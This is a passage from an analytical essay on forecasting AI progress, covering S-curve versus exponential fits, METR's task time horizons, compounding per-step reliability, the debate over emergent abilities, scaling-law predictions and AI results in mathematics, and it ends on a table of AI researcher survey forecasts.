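If each measurement can be off by 20 percent, the bend shows only when the curve has reached about a fifth of its ceiling, two doubling times before the midpoint. By then, at most a fivefold improvement is left. Averaging many measurements removes some of the noise, but the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate hides part of the bend.

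Before growth starts to slow, the data determine the product K · e^(−rt₀), but not the ceiling K and the midpoint t₀ separately. A forecaster can double the assumed ceiling, move the midpoint one doubling time later, and fit the early data about equally well. For example, a quantity that stands at 1 today could have a ceiling of 100 or 100,000. The two curves differ by about 1 percent today, but their midpoints are about ten doubling times apart.

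Data that show no visible slowdown in exponential growth rule out a ceiling just above the present level. If the measurements have 20 percent noise, the ceiling is probably at least five times the latest measurement. This gives some support for extending the trend by one or two doublings, but not by ten.

### Two ways to get the date wrong

A technology at level x₀ needs n = log₂(θ/x₀) doublings to reach a threshold θ, which takes n · T years if the doubling time is T years. Misjudging the threshold by a factor of k shifts the forecast date by T · log₂(k) years, and misjudging the doubling time by ΔT years shifts it by n · ΔT years.

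Suppose the threshold is 1,000 times the present level, which is ten doublings away. If the doubling time is six months, the forecast is five years. If users need four times as much as the forecaster thought, the threshold will be reached one year later than forecast. If the doubling time is instead seven months, it will be reached ten months later than forecast.

The error from misestimating the doubling time shrinks as the technology approaches the threshold, because fewer doublings remain. The error from misestimating the threshold doesn't shrink until users start to switch and reveal what they needed. Kodak's forecasters had the second problem, and more years of data on sensors would not have solved it.

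### How well trends have predicted costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on historical data. Starting from a past date, they projected a technology's cost from its previous five yearly changes and compared the projection with the actual later costs. They made 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to Japanese beer.

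In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount μ plus a random shock of typical size σ. The shocks accumulate, so even a forecaster who knows μ exactly becomes less accurate further ahead. The expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, is

σ² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

In the last bracket, the term τ comes from accumulated shocks and the term τ²/m from misjudging the trend. The second term becomes larger than the first once the forecast reaches further into the future than the data reach into the past. Farmer and Lafond found that errors in the historical forecasts grew much as the model predicts, once they allowed for one year's shock carrying over into the next.

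Dividing the typical error by μ converts it into years of progress. Transistor costs fell by about 39 percent a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24 on the logarithmic scale. A typical ten-year forecast based on the 38-year record would miss the cost by a factor of 2.4, which is only 1.8 years of progress. Aluminium costs fell by about 2 percent a year, with shocks of 0.08. A typical ten-year forecast would miss by a factor of only 1.3, but that is nearly 15 years of progress. Both errors would be somewhat larger if the calculation included the carry-over between years. The price of a fast-improving technology can therefore be hard to predict even when the date it will reach a given price is fairly predictable.

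These results support premise 1 for many technologies, but the sample was chosen partly in hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of these records could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also chose their data mainly by availability, and a technology that never reached the market usually has no price series.

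Expert forecasts were not necessarily more accurate than extrapolated trends. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

Adding data on production improves cost forecasts only a little. In 2013 Bela Nagy and colleagues compared several rules for predicting costs, and Farmer and Lafond report that two performed best, roughly equally well: Moore's law (costs fall steadily over time) and Wright's law (costs fall steadily as cumulative production grows). *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes Nagy's team as putting Wright's law slightly ahead and concluding that technological progress is forecastable. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found a small advantage for Wright's law, but the two laws' forecasts were nearly always wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Getting the same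 date from both laws therefore gives a forecaster little more reason for confidence than getting it from one.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known exponential trend in AI is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI model then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

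log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, or 2^(α/β). (This is also a logistic curve, but it relates success to the length of a task. It does not describe growth over time.) The time horizon doesn't measure how long a model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

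The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with 228 tasks. The last row comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon (hours) | Confidence interval (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
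| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.8–12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 5–66 |

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates in May 2026, at about 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks.

Progress seems to have sped up. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months, and its November 2026 estimate is 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a similar speedup in several other measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, though perhaps not for tasks whose answers are hard to check.

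However, the estimate also depends on where the trend line starts and which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Its older set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023. The November figure is half the original one but longer than the shortest January figure.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, which matches METR's figure in November, so growth had not slowed by then. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but the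 growth factor has changed at least once, so Premise 1 holds only loosely for them.

### Why measurement is getting harder

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the test tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to eight hours or 20.

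Longer tasks are expensive to build. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take several weeks off from their jobs to attempt one. In the January update, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the other 26.

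Errors in the human times affect the time horizon more than its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people's times typically differ, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR hired stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and affect the doubling time.

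Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but the pace of future doublings depends on how difficulty increases with task length. If week-long and month-long tasks are also about equally difficult, models could go from one to the other very quickly, whereas a steep rise in difficulty between them would mean slower doublings at the same rate of progress.

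The November update also included open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon for such work would be hard to calculate because the calculation requires a clear line between success and failure.

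### A forecast from 27 hours

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and a year is about 2,000. The table starts from the November 2026 figure of 27 hours and uses METR's newest and oldest doubling times.

| Length of task | Doublings left | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 167 hours | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months | 44 months |

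Models would reach month-long tasks between about September 2027 and June 2028, and year-long tasks between late 2028 and mid-2030. The range widens from nine months to 22 because the error in the doubling time adds up over every remaining doubling.

Over a short period, a forecast can be fairly accurate even if it uses the wrong doubling time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculates that the old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is only about half a doubling more.

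The table shows when AI would reach a certain number on a benchmark, but a firm deciding whether to rely on AI may have a different threshold. If all the horizons are wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers, the dates move by 1.2 doublings, which is about four months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one.

Reliability matters more. Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50 percent success but only about 4 hours at 80 percent. The difference is two doublings, so a user who needs 80 percent success has to wait 7 to 14 months longer than one who needs 50 percent. METR has no estimate for 99 percent success, and making one would require many more very short tasks. If the curve that fits the two Mythos figures also held at 99 percent, the time horizon would be about ten minutes. That is 6.6 doublings below the 50 percent figure, or an extra wait of two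 to four years.

Real work also differs from benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23 percent of internal research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46 percent in October. That suggests a 50 percent time horizon of two to three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. If that ratio stayed constant, it would delay the dates in the table by another one to two years.

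In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a larger gap at 80 percent success. He puts the time horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert on it may be up to ten times as fast.

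Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, so exponential growth would close it within a few years. His stronger objection is that the time horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted from benchmark trends. If he is right, the gap is widening, and adding a fixed delay to a benchmark forecast will still give a date that is too early.

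### The S-curve that ended in 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest being GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow.

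A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so it can at most double after that. On the tasks METR was using at the time, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August. If the midpoint fell between those two releases, the ceiling would be roughly three to five hours.

Models passed that ceiling almost immediately. METR had already published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, which Ge and colleagues did not include. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month their paper came out. The 27 hours reported in November 2026 is at least five times the implied ceiling, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

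The method helps explain the mistake. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, while METR works with its logarithm. On their scale, missing GPT-5 by half an hour matters far more than missing GPT-3 by 90 percent, so a few recent models determined the shape of the curve. Their S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but METR had not tried to minimise that error. The S-curve also had an extra parameter, and the researchers tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They acknowledge these problems and say that data alone cannot rule out either kind of growth.

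Measurement error makes the bend in an S-curve even harder to detect early. The confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about half the estimate to about twice it. An S-curve falls to half the height of the matching exponential only at its midpoint, so a single measurement with errors that large can't reveal the bend before then. METR avoids fitting S-curves for a similar reason, warning that small changes in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

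This uncertainty also weakens the case for continued growth. METR finds no sign of a slowdown, but its measurements would probably look much the same if the ceiling were only a few doublings away.

Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for the reasoning skills that companies began to train into models in 2024. The curves' estimated midpoints were November 2024 and June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's projection until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November results don't show this plateau, so this forecast has also failed so far.

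The idea behind it could still be right. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can keep growing rapidly as one component after another levels off, and stops growing only after the last one does. If AI progress works this way, exponential growth continues for as long as researchers keep finding new components. A chart of past time horizons can't show whether the next component will arrive in time, which is also what Kurzweil and Curry disagreed about.

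### How long an unexplained trend lasts

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses Ge and colleagues' curve as his main example of people expecting a trend to flatten just when they happen to study it. He also cites the solar forecasts and the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would level off. He agrees that every exponential ends, and thinks the best way to predict when is to understand the process behind it.

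For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted a years, the probability that it lasts at least another s years is

P = a / (a + s).

He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which made it seven years old. The formula then gives an even chance of at least seven more years and a 22 percent chance that the trend ends within two. (Alexander also calls seven years the average, but the average under this formula is infinite. Seven years is the median.)

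The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander writes that a forecaster should count from the last time the trend changed shape. If the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 counts as such a change, the present trend is only about two years old and has a 50 percent chance of ending within two more.

Lindy's law also gives odds for the forecast from 27 hours. The seven-month doubling trend, counted from 2019, would have to last another 44 months to reach the year-long task, and its estimated chance of lasting that long is 66 percent. The 3.6-month doubling trend, counted from 2024, would have to last only another 22 months, but its estimated chance is lower, at 52 percent. The formula estimates only how long the present rate will last, so growth could become either faster or slower when the trend ends.

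Lindy's law also assumes that the observer comes across the trend at a random point in its life. But people mostly started arguing about time horizons after several years of rapid growth had made them important. Alexander's examples aren't random either, because he chose cases where the forecasters were wrong. His best defence is that the law is a starting point for people who know nothing else. AI forecasters know something about the supply of chips, electricity and money, and he thinks anyone who predicts a ceiling should either use such knowledge or explain why the law doesn't apply.

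### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, replied to the excitement over Mythos Preview's result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He calls the expectation of endless doubling the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first months, but it won't keep growing at that rate into adulthood. He suggests that shortages of energy or chips could slow AI, and that companies may be building tools especially suited to software benchmarks.

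Marcus's example of a growing baby shows that a doubling rate need not last, but it makes the end of growth look too easy to predict. Parents know roughly how much an adult weighs, so they can estimate how few doublings are left. Nobody has a comparable record of completed AI trends. Marcus gives neither a time horizon at which growth should stop nor a date, so no single new model can prove his warning wrong.

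He also objects that 50 percent success is a low standard and that reliability is the main weakness of current AI. This is a strong argument against treating a 16-hour time horizon as the ability to do 16 hours of a programmer's job. It is a weaker argument against the trend, because METR finds that time horizons at 50 and 80 percent have grown at very similar rates. A stricter standard then delays the date by a fixed number of doubling times. It is unknown whether this also holds at 99 percent.

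Marcus's third point is that the measurements cover only software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, although with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends from very different starting levels. METR expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, which take three to six years at the two rates in the table.

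His most specific suggestion is that recent gains came largely from combining models with tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, which work best where a computer can verify the answer. Whether the model or the tool improved makes little difference to a programmer, but it matters for the ceiling because such progress could continue in software and mathematics while levelling off in work that only people can judge. The evaluations that METR's researchers rejected in November fit this view, although one round of tests can't show whether models have reached a limit in such work or are still in the slow phase of progress.

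## Whether AI abilities jump or only appear to

Successive AI models can keep failing at a task while getting steadily better at its steps. To a user, the task then seems to go from impossible to routine within a few releases. Since 2022, researchers have debated how many of AI's apparent jumps reflect this gradual improvement and how many are abilities that models really did acquire all at once.

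### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it finishes the task with probability p^50.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes a 50-step task in about one attempt in 200, so most users would conclude that it can't do the task. If its error rate per step then halves every year, its chance of finishing rises from 0.5 percent to 8, 28, 53 and 73 percent over the next four years. Longer tasks become possible later, but going from 10 percent success to 90 percent takes about 4.4 halvings of the error rate whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000.

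In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turn the formula around. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, a model that is 99 percent reliable at each step has about an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5 percent reliability, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps. The gain of half a percentage point would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can do. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, time horizons therefore grow exponentially.

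The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, whatever happened before it, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words, each with a number. They named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models didn't need a plan or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

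The models also made more mistakes when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and larger models were no less affected. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not have this weakness. In a related test with many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100. A change of method can evidently bring several doublings at once in the number of steps a model can complete.

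Recovery from errors has a similar effect. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of steps right at first but notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 100 then stays wrong, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 0.5 percent to 61 percent. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts at METR's tasks and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while older ones tended to repeat failed actions.

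Researchers disagree about whether failure becomes more or less likely as a real task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that models have a constant *hazard*, meaning that a model that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of the task, measured in human working time. Time horizons at 80 percent success would then be about a third as long as those at 50 percent, but Kwa and colleagues had found them to be only a sixth to a quarter as long. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the hazard falls during a task.

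Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that a constant hazard within every task would produce the same data if some tasks were harder than others. Successes on long tasks would then come mostly from the easy ones. Repeated runs can help distinguish this explanation from a falling hazard, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. For five leading models in METR's older data, the repeated runs were evidence against a falling hazard, though only under assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

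This matters most to users who need high reliability. Ord notes that two curves can fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the task length a model can complete 99 percent of the time.

### The debate about emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. In one, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training).

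Another example was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that this type of model was unsuited to the test. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much computation, and it beat chance.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the tests. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option.

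When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how much of each answer was wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they added more test questions, they found that the small models were already better than chance. A low success rate is easy to miss with too few questions. A model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time has a 61 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

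Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that exact matching can hide gradual gains. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer, which is that multiple-choice scoring also involves a threshold. If there are two options, the probability a model gives to the right one can rise from 10 to 49 percent while its answer is still marked wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the probabilities themselves, the jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

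However, their mathematical model assumes that errors are independent, which they concede in a footnote is not true. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Finding a smooth measure afterwards also doesn't let a forecaster predict when a jump will happen. Wei and colleagues had found that models were assigning more probability to correct answers well before their scores rose, but the researchers could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

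Later experiments found jumps that better scoring does not remove. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their *random seed*, which sets a model's starting state and the order of its training data. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do it and a group that mostly could not. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose fairly smoothly, but a chart of one model per size could show a sudden jump.

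Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, investigated when such an ability appears during training. They used ten copies each of five small language models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The ability to do this appeared abruptly, at a different point in each copy, and on average earlier in larger models. It coincided with a change in the model's *attention patterns*, which determine how much weight it gives to each earlier word. When the researchers copied the later patterns into the version of the model from just before the jump, most of the ability appeared at once.

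So Schaeffer and colleagues are right about many of the published examples, but some jumps are real. The experiments that found real jumps used small or partly retrained models, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading model to see how often its abilities jump too. If they do, a developer might be able to forecast the chance that its next model will have a given ability, but not whether it will.

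### Predicting the gains

Developers commonly train small models and extend the trend to estimate how a large one will perform. This works well for a model's average error in predicting text, but less well for particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

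Newer methods predict AI models' scores more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of many earlier models to learn how scores tend to develop. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the standard S-shaped curve.

Near-zero scores are a harder problem, because they leave no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models hints. In one version, they show the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden, and vary how many. Small models that fail the original problem succeed with enough help, and more help has much the same effect as a larger model. The simplest form of their rule is

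accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of the computation used in training, H is the amount of help, and σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate the three β values from small models with hints. They then set H to zero and C to the size of the large model.

One test used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to predict how a model trained with 10^23 would do on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The large model got 25.9 percent right. The forecast made with hints was within 3 percentage points of that, while the standard method was off by 13. Over several families of models and three benchmarks, the typical error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

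A thousandfold extrapolation that comes this close is strong evidence that at least some apparent jumps are predictable. But van Adrichem and colleagues already had the large models' results, and they left out cases where even the largest model scored zero. The hints also have to come from a worked solution or a stronger model, which limits their use for abilities that no model has yet.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarised the evidence for governments in February, states that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. According to the report, researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The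 results with hints came out nine months later and are a reason for more optimism, at least about tasks with known answers.

### When only a finished task counts

A jump that comes entirely from the scoring rule can still be real for the user. A customer who asks for a working program gets little from one with 49 correct steps and a fatal mistake. For that customer, all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure, and a score based on the share of correct steps would be misleading.

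How much the jump matters also depends on how long it takes to check the model's work. Suppose the 50-step task takes a person 10 hours, the model's attempt takes almost no time, and checking it takes an hour. If the attempt fails, the person does the work from scratch. If the model succeeds with probability P, the expected time is 1 + 10 · (1 − P) hours. At 90 percent reliability per step, this is 10.95 hours, longer than doing the task without the model. At 99 percent it is about 5 hours, and at 99.9 percent about 1.5. Using the model saves time once it succeeds in more than one attempt in ten, well before it becomes dependable.

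If a computer can easily check the result, the user can let the model keep trying. A model that succeeds 0.5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts. Abilities can therefore become useful much earlier in fields where computers can check results easily and reliably.

Forecasters and users need different measures. Accuracy on single steps can give forecasters early warning of a change while the all-or-nothing score for the whole task is still near zero. To predict when the change will come, they also need to know how many steps the task has, how well the model recovers from mistakes and the consequences of a failed attempt.

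### Steady on one scale, explosive on another

The same models can seem to improve steadily or explosively depending on the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains, combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that a model with capability C scores

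σ(α(C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate all these numbers together. This lets them compare models that never took the same test.

On this scale, the best models' scores rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues compared the scale with METR's time horizons and found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its score. A steady gain in C therefore multiplies the time horizon by the same factor each year, and a gain of 0.55 units a year doubles it about every four months. The table applies the formula to three models.

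| Model | Released | Capability | Time horizon from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2.22 | 37 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

The two gains in capability are almost equal on the index, at 0.41 and 0.43 units, but in minutes the second gain is five times as large as the first. The same models would therefore show steady progress on a chart of the index and sharply accelerating progress on a chart of minutes.

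Neither scale is simply correct. Time horizons have a natural unit and a true zero, so it makes sense to call one twice as long as another. But ability is unlikely to grow in proportion to them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than double its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous AI progress.

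The index avoids this absurdity, but its even spacing comes partly from the logistic curve that Ho and colleagues assumed when converting scores into capability. A different S-shaped curve would stretch some gaps between models and shrink others. The index also depends on which benchmarks are included. If researchers add many coding tests, models good at coding move up. A single number also doesn't show where a model is stronger or weaker. For example, Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

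A good scale would give equal steps the same meaning everywhere, change little when researchers swapped one set of tests for another, and predict results not used to build it. The index does fairly well on prediction, explaining 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, compared with 62 percent for the typical single benchmark. For someone deciding whether to rely on AI, though, the most useful scale is the one most directly relevant to the decision, such as the share of a firm's own tasks that a model completes without correction.

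A straight line on the index and an exponential in hours give the same forecast, because the choice of scale doesn't change the date at which a model passes a fixed threshold. The scale matters when people extend a trend by eye. Someone who draws a straight line through a chart of hours will expect far too little progress, which is the mistake in premise 3.

### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

In five years, AI went from failing school mathematics to solving famous open problems. In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a version of GPT-3 trained on problems from the set got about a third right. In 2022 Google's PaLM got 18 percent right when it answered directly and 57 percent when prompted to write out its steps. Wei and colleagues classify the use of written steps as an emergent ability, because it helped only in models trained with roughly 10^23 operations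 or more.

In July 2024, systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was a silver-medal score, although some solutions took up to three days. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, a gold-medal score.

In the autumn of 2026, AI went on to solve or help solve problems that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper in which its model Claude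 gave a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

School benchmarks were a poor guide to this, because once models get nearly everything right, the scores can't measure further progress. The Olympiad was a better sign, since its problems require original proofs, but every problem has a solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours.

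A forecast based on how long the problems take people would have put the first of these proofs much later. Olympiad contestants have nine hours for six problems, or an hour and a half for each. Suppose an open problem takes ten years of full-time work, or 20,000 hours. AI time horizons would have to double nearly 14 times to cover that difference, which would take about four years even at the fastest recent rate METR has measured. The first proof came 15 months after the gold medals. In November 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured for a public model on its software tasks was only 27 hours.

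Part of the explanation may be that mathematicians need only one correct proof, and a computer can check it. A research group can therefore discard hundreds of failed attempts, whereas a time horizon requires success in half of all attempts. Decades of human work on a problem also include many dead ends, so the time spent may be a poor guide to the length of the successful argument.

FrontierMath was probably the most direct measure. Epoch AI introduced this set of very hard problems with checkable answers in November 2024, and leading models at first solved less than 2 percent of them. Ho and colleagues later placed its hardest tier well above the best models on their scale, but warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models scored near zero on them. Hints would not have closed the gap between these problems and open ones, because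 nobody had worked solutions to the open problems.

The number of famous problems solved doesn't reflect partial progress, because a proof with one missing step doesn't count. By that measure, AI mathematics jumped in the autumn of 2026, although the hardest problems that models could solve had been getting harder for five years. Anyone who followed that trend had good reason to expect research mathematics to come next, but couldn't have predicted the year from any of these measures.

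## How well AI progress has been forecast

In a large 2016 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to be able to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066, but it reached that level in 2026. Respondents also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, which still hadn't happened by November 2026.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers. She repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and about 740 respondents, most of them new. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023) compared both sets of forecasts with what had happened. The table shows six of the 32 milestones, with outcomes updated to late 2026.

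| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
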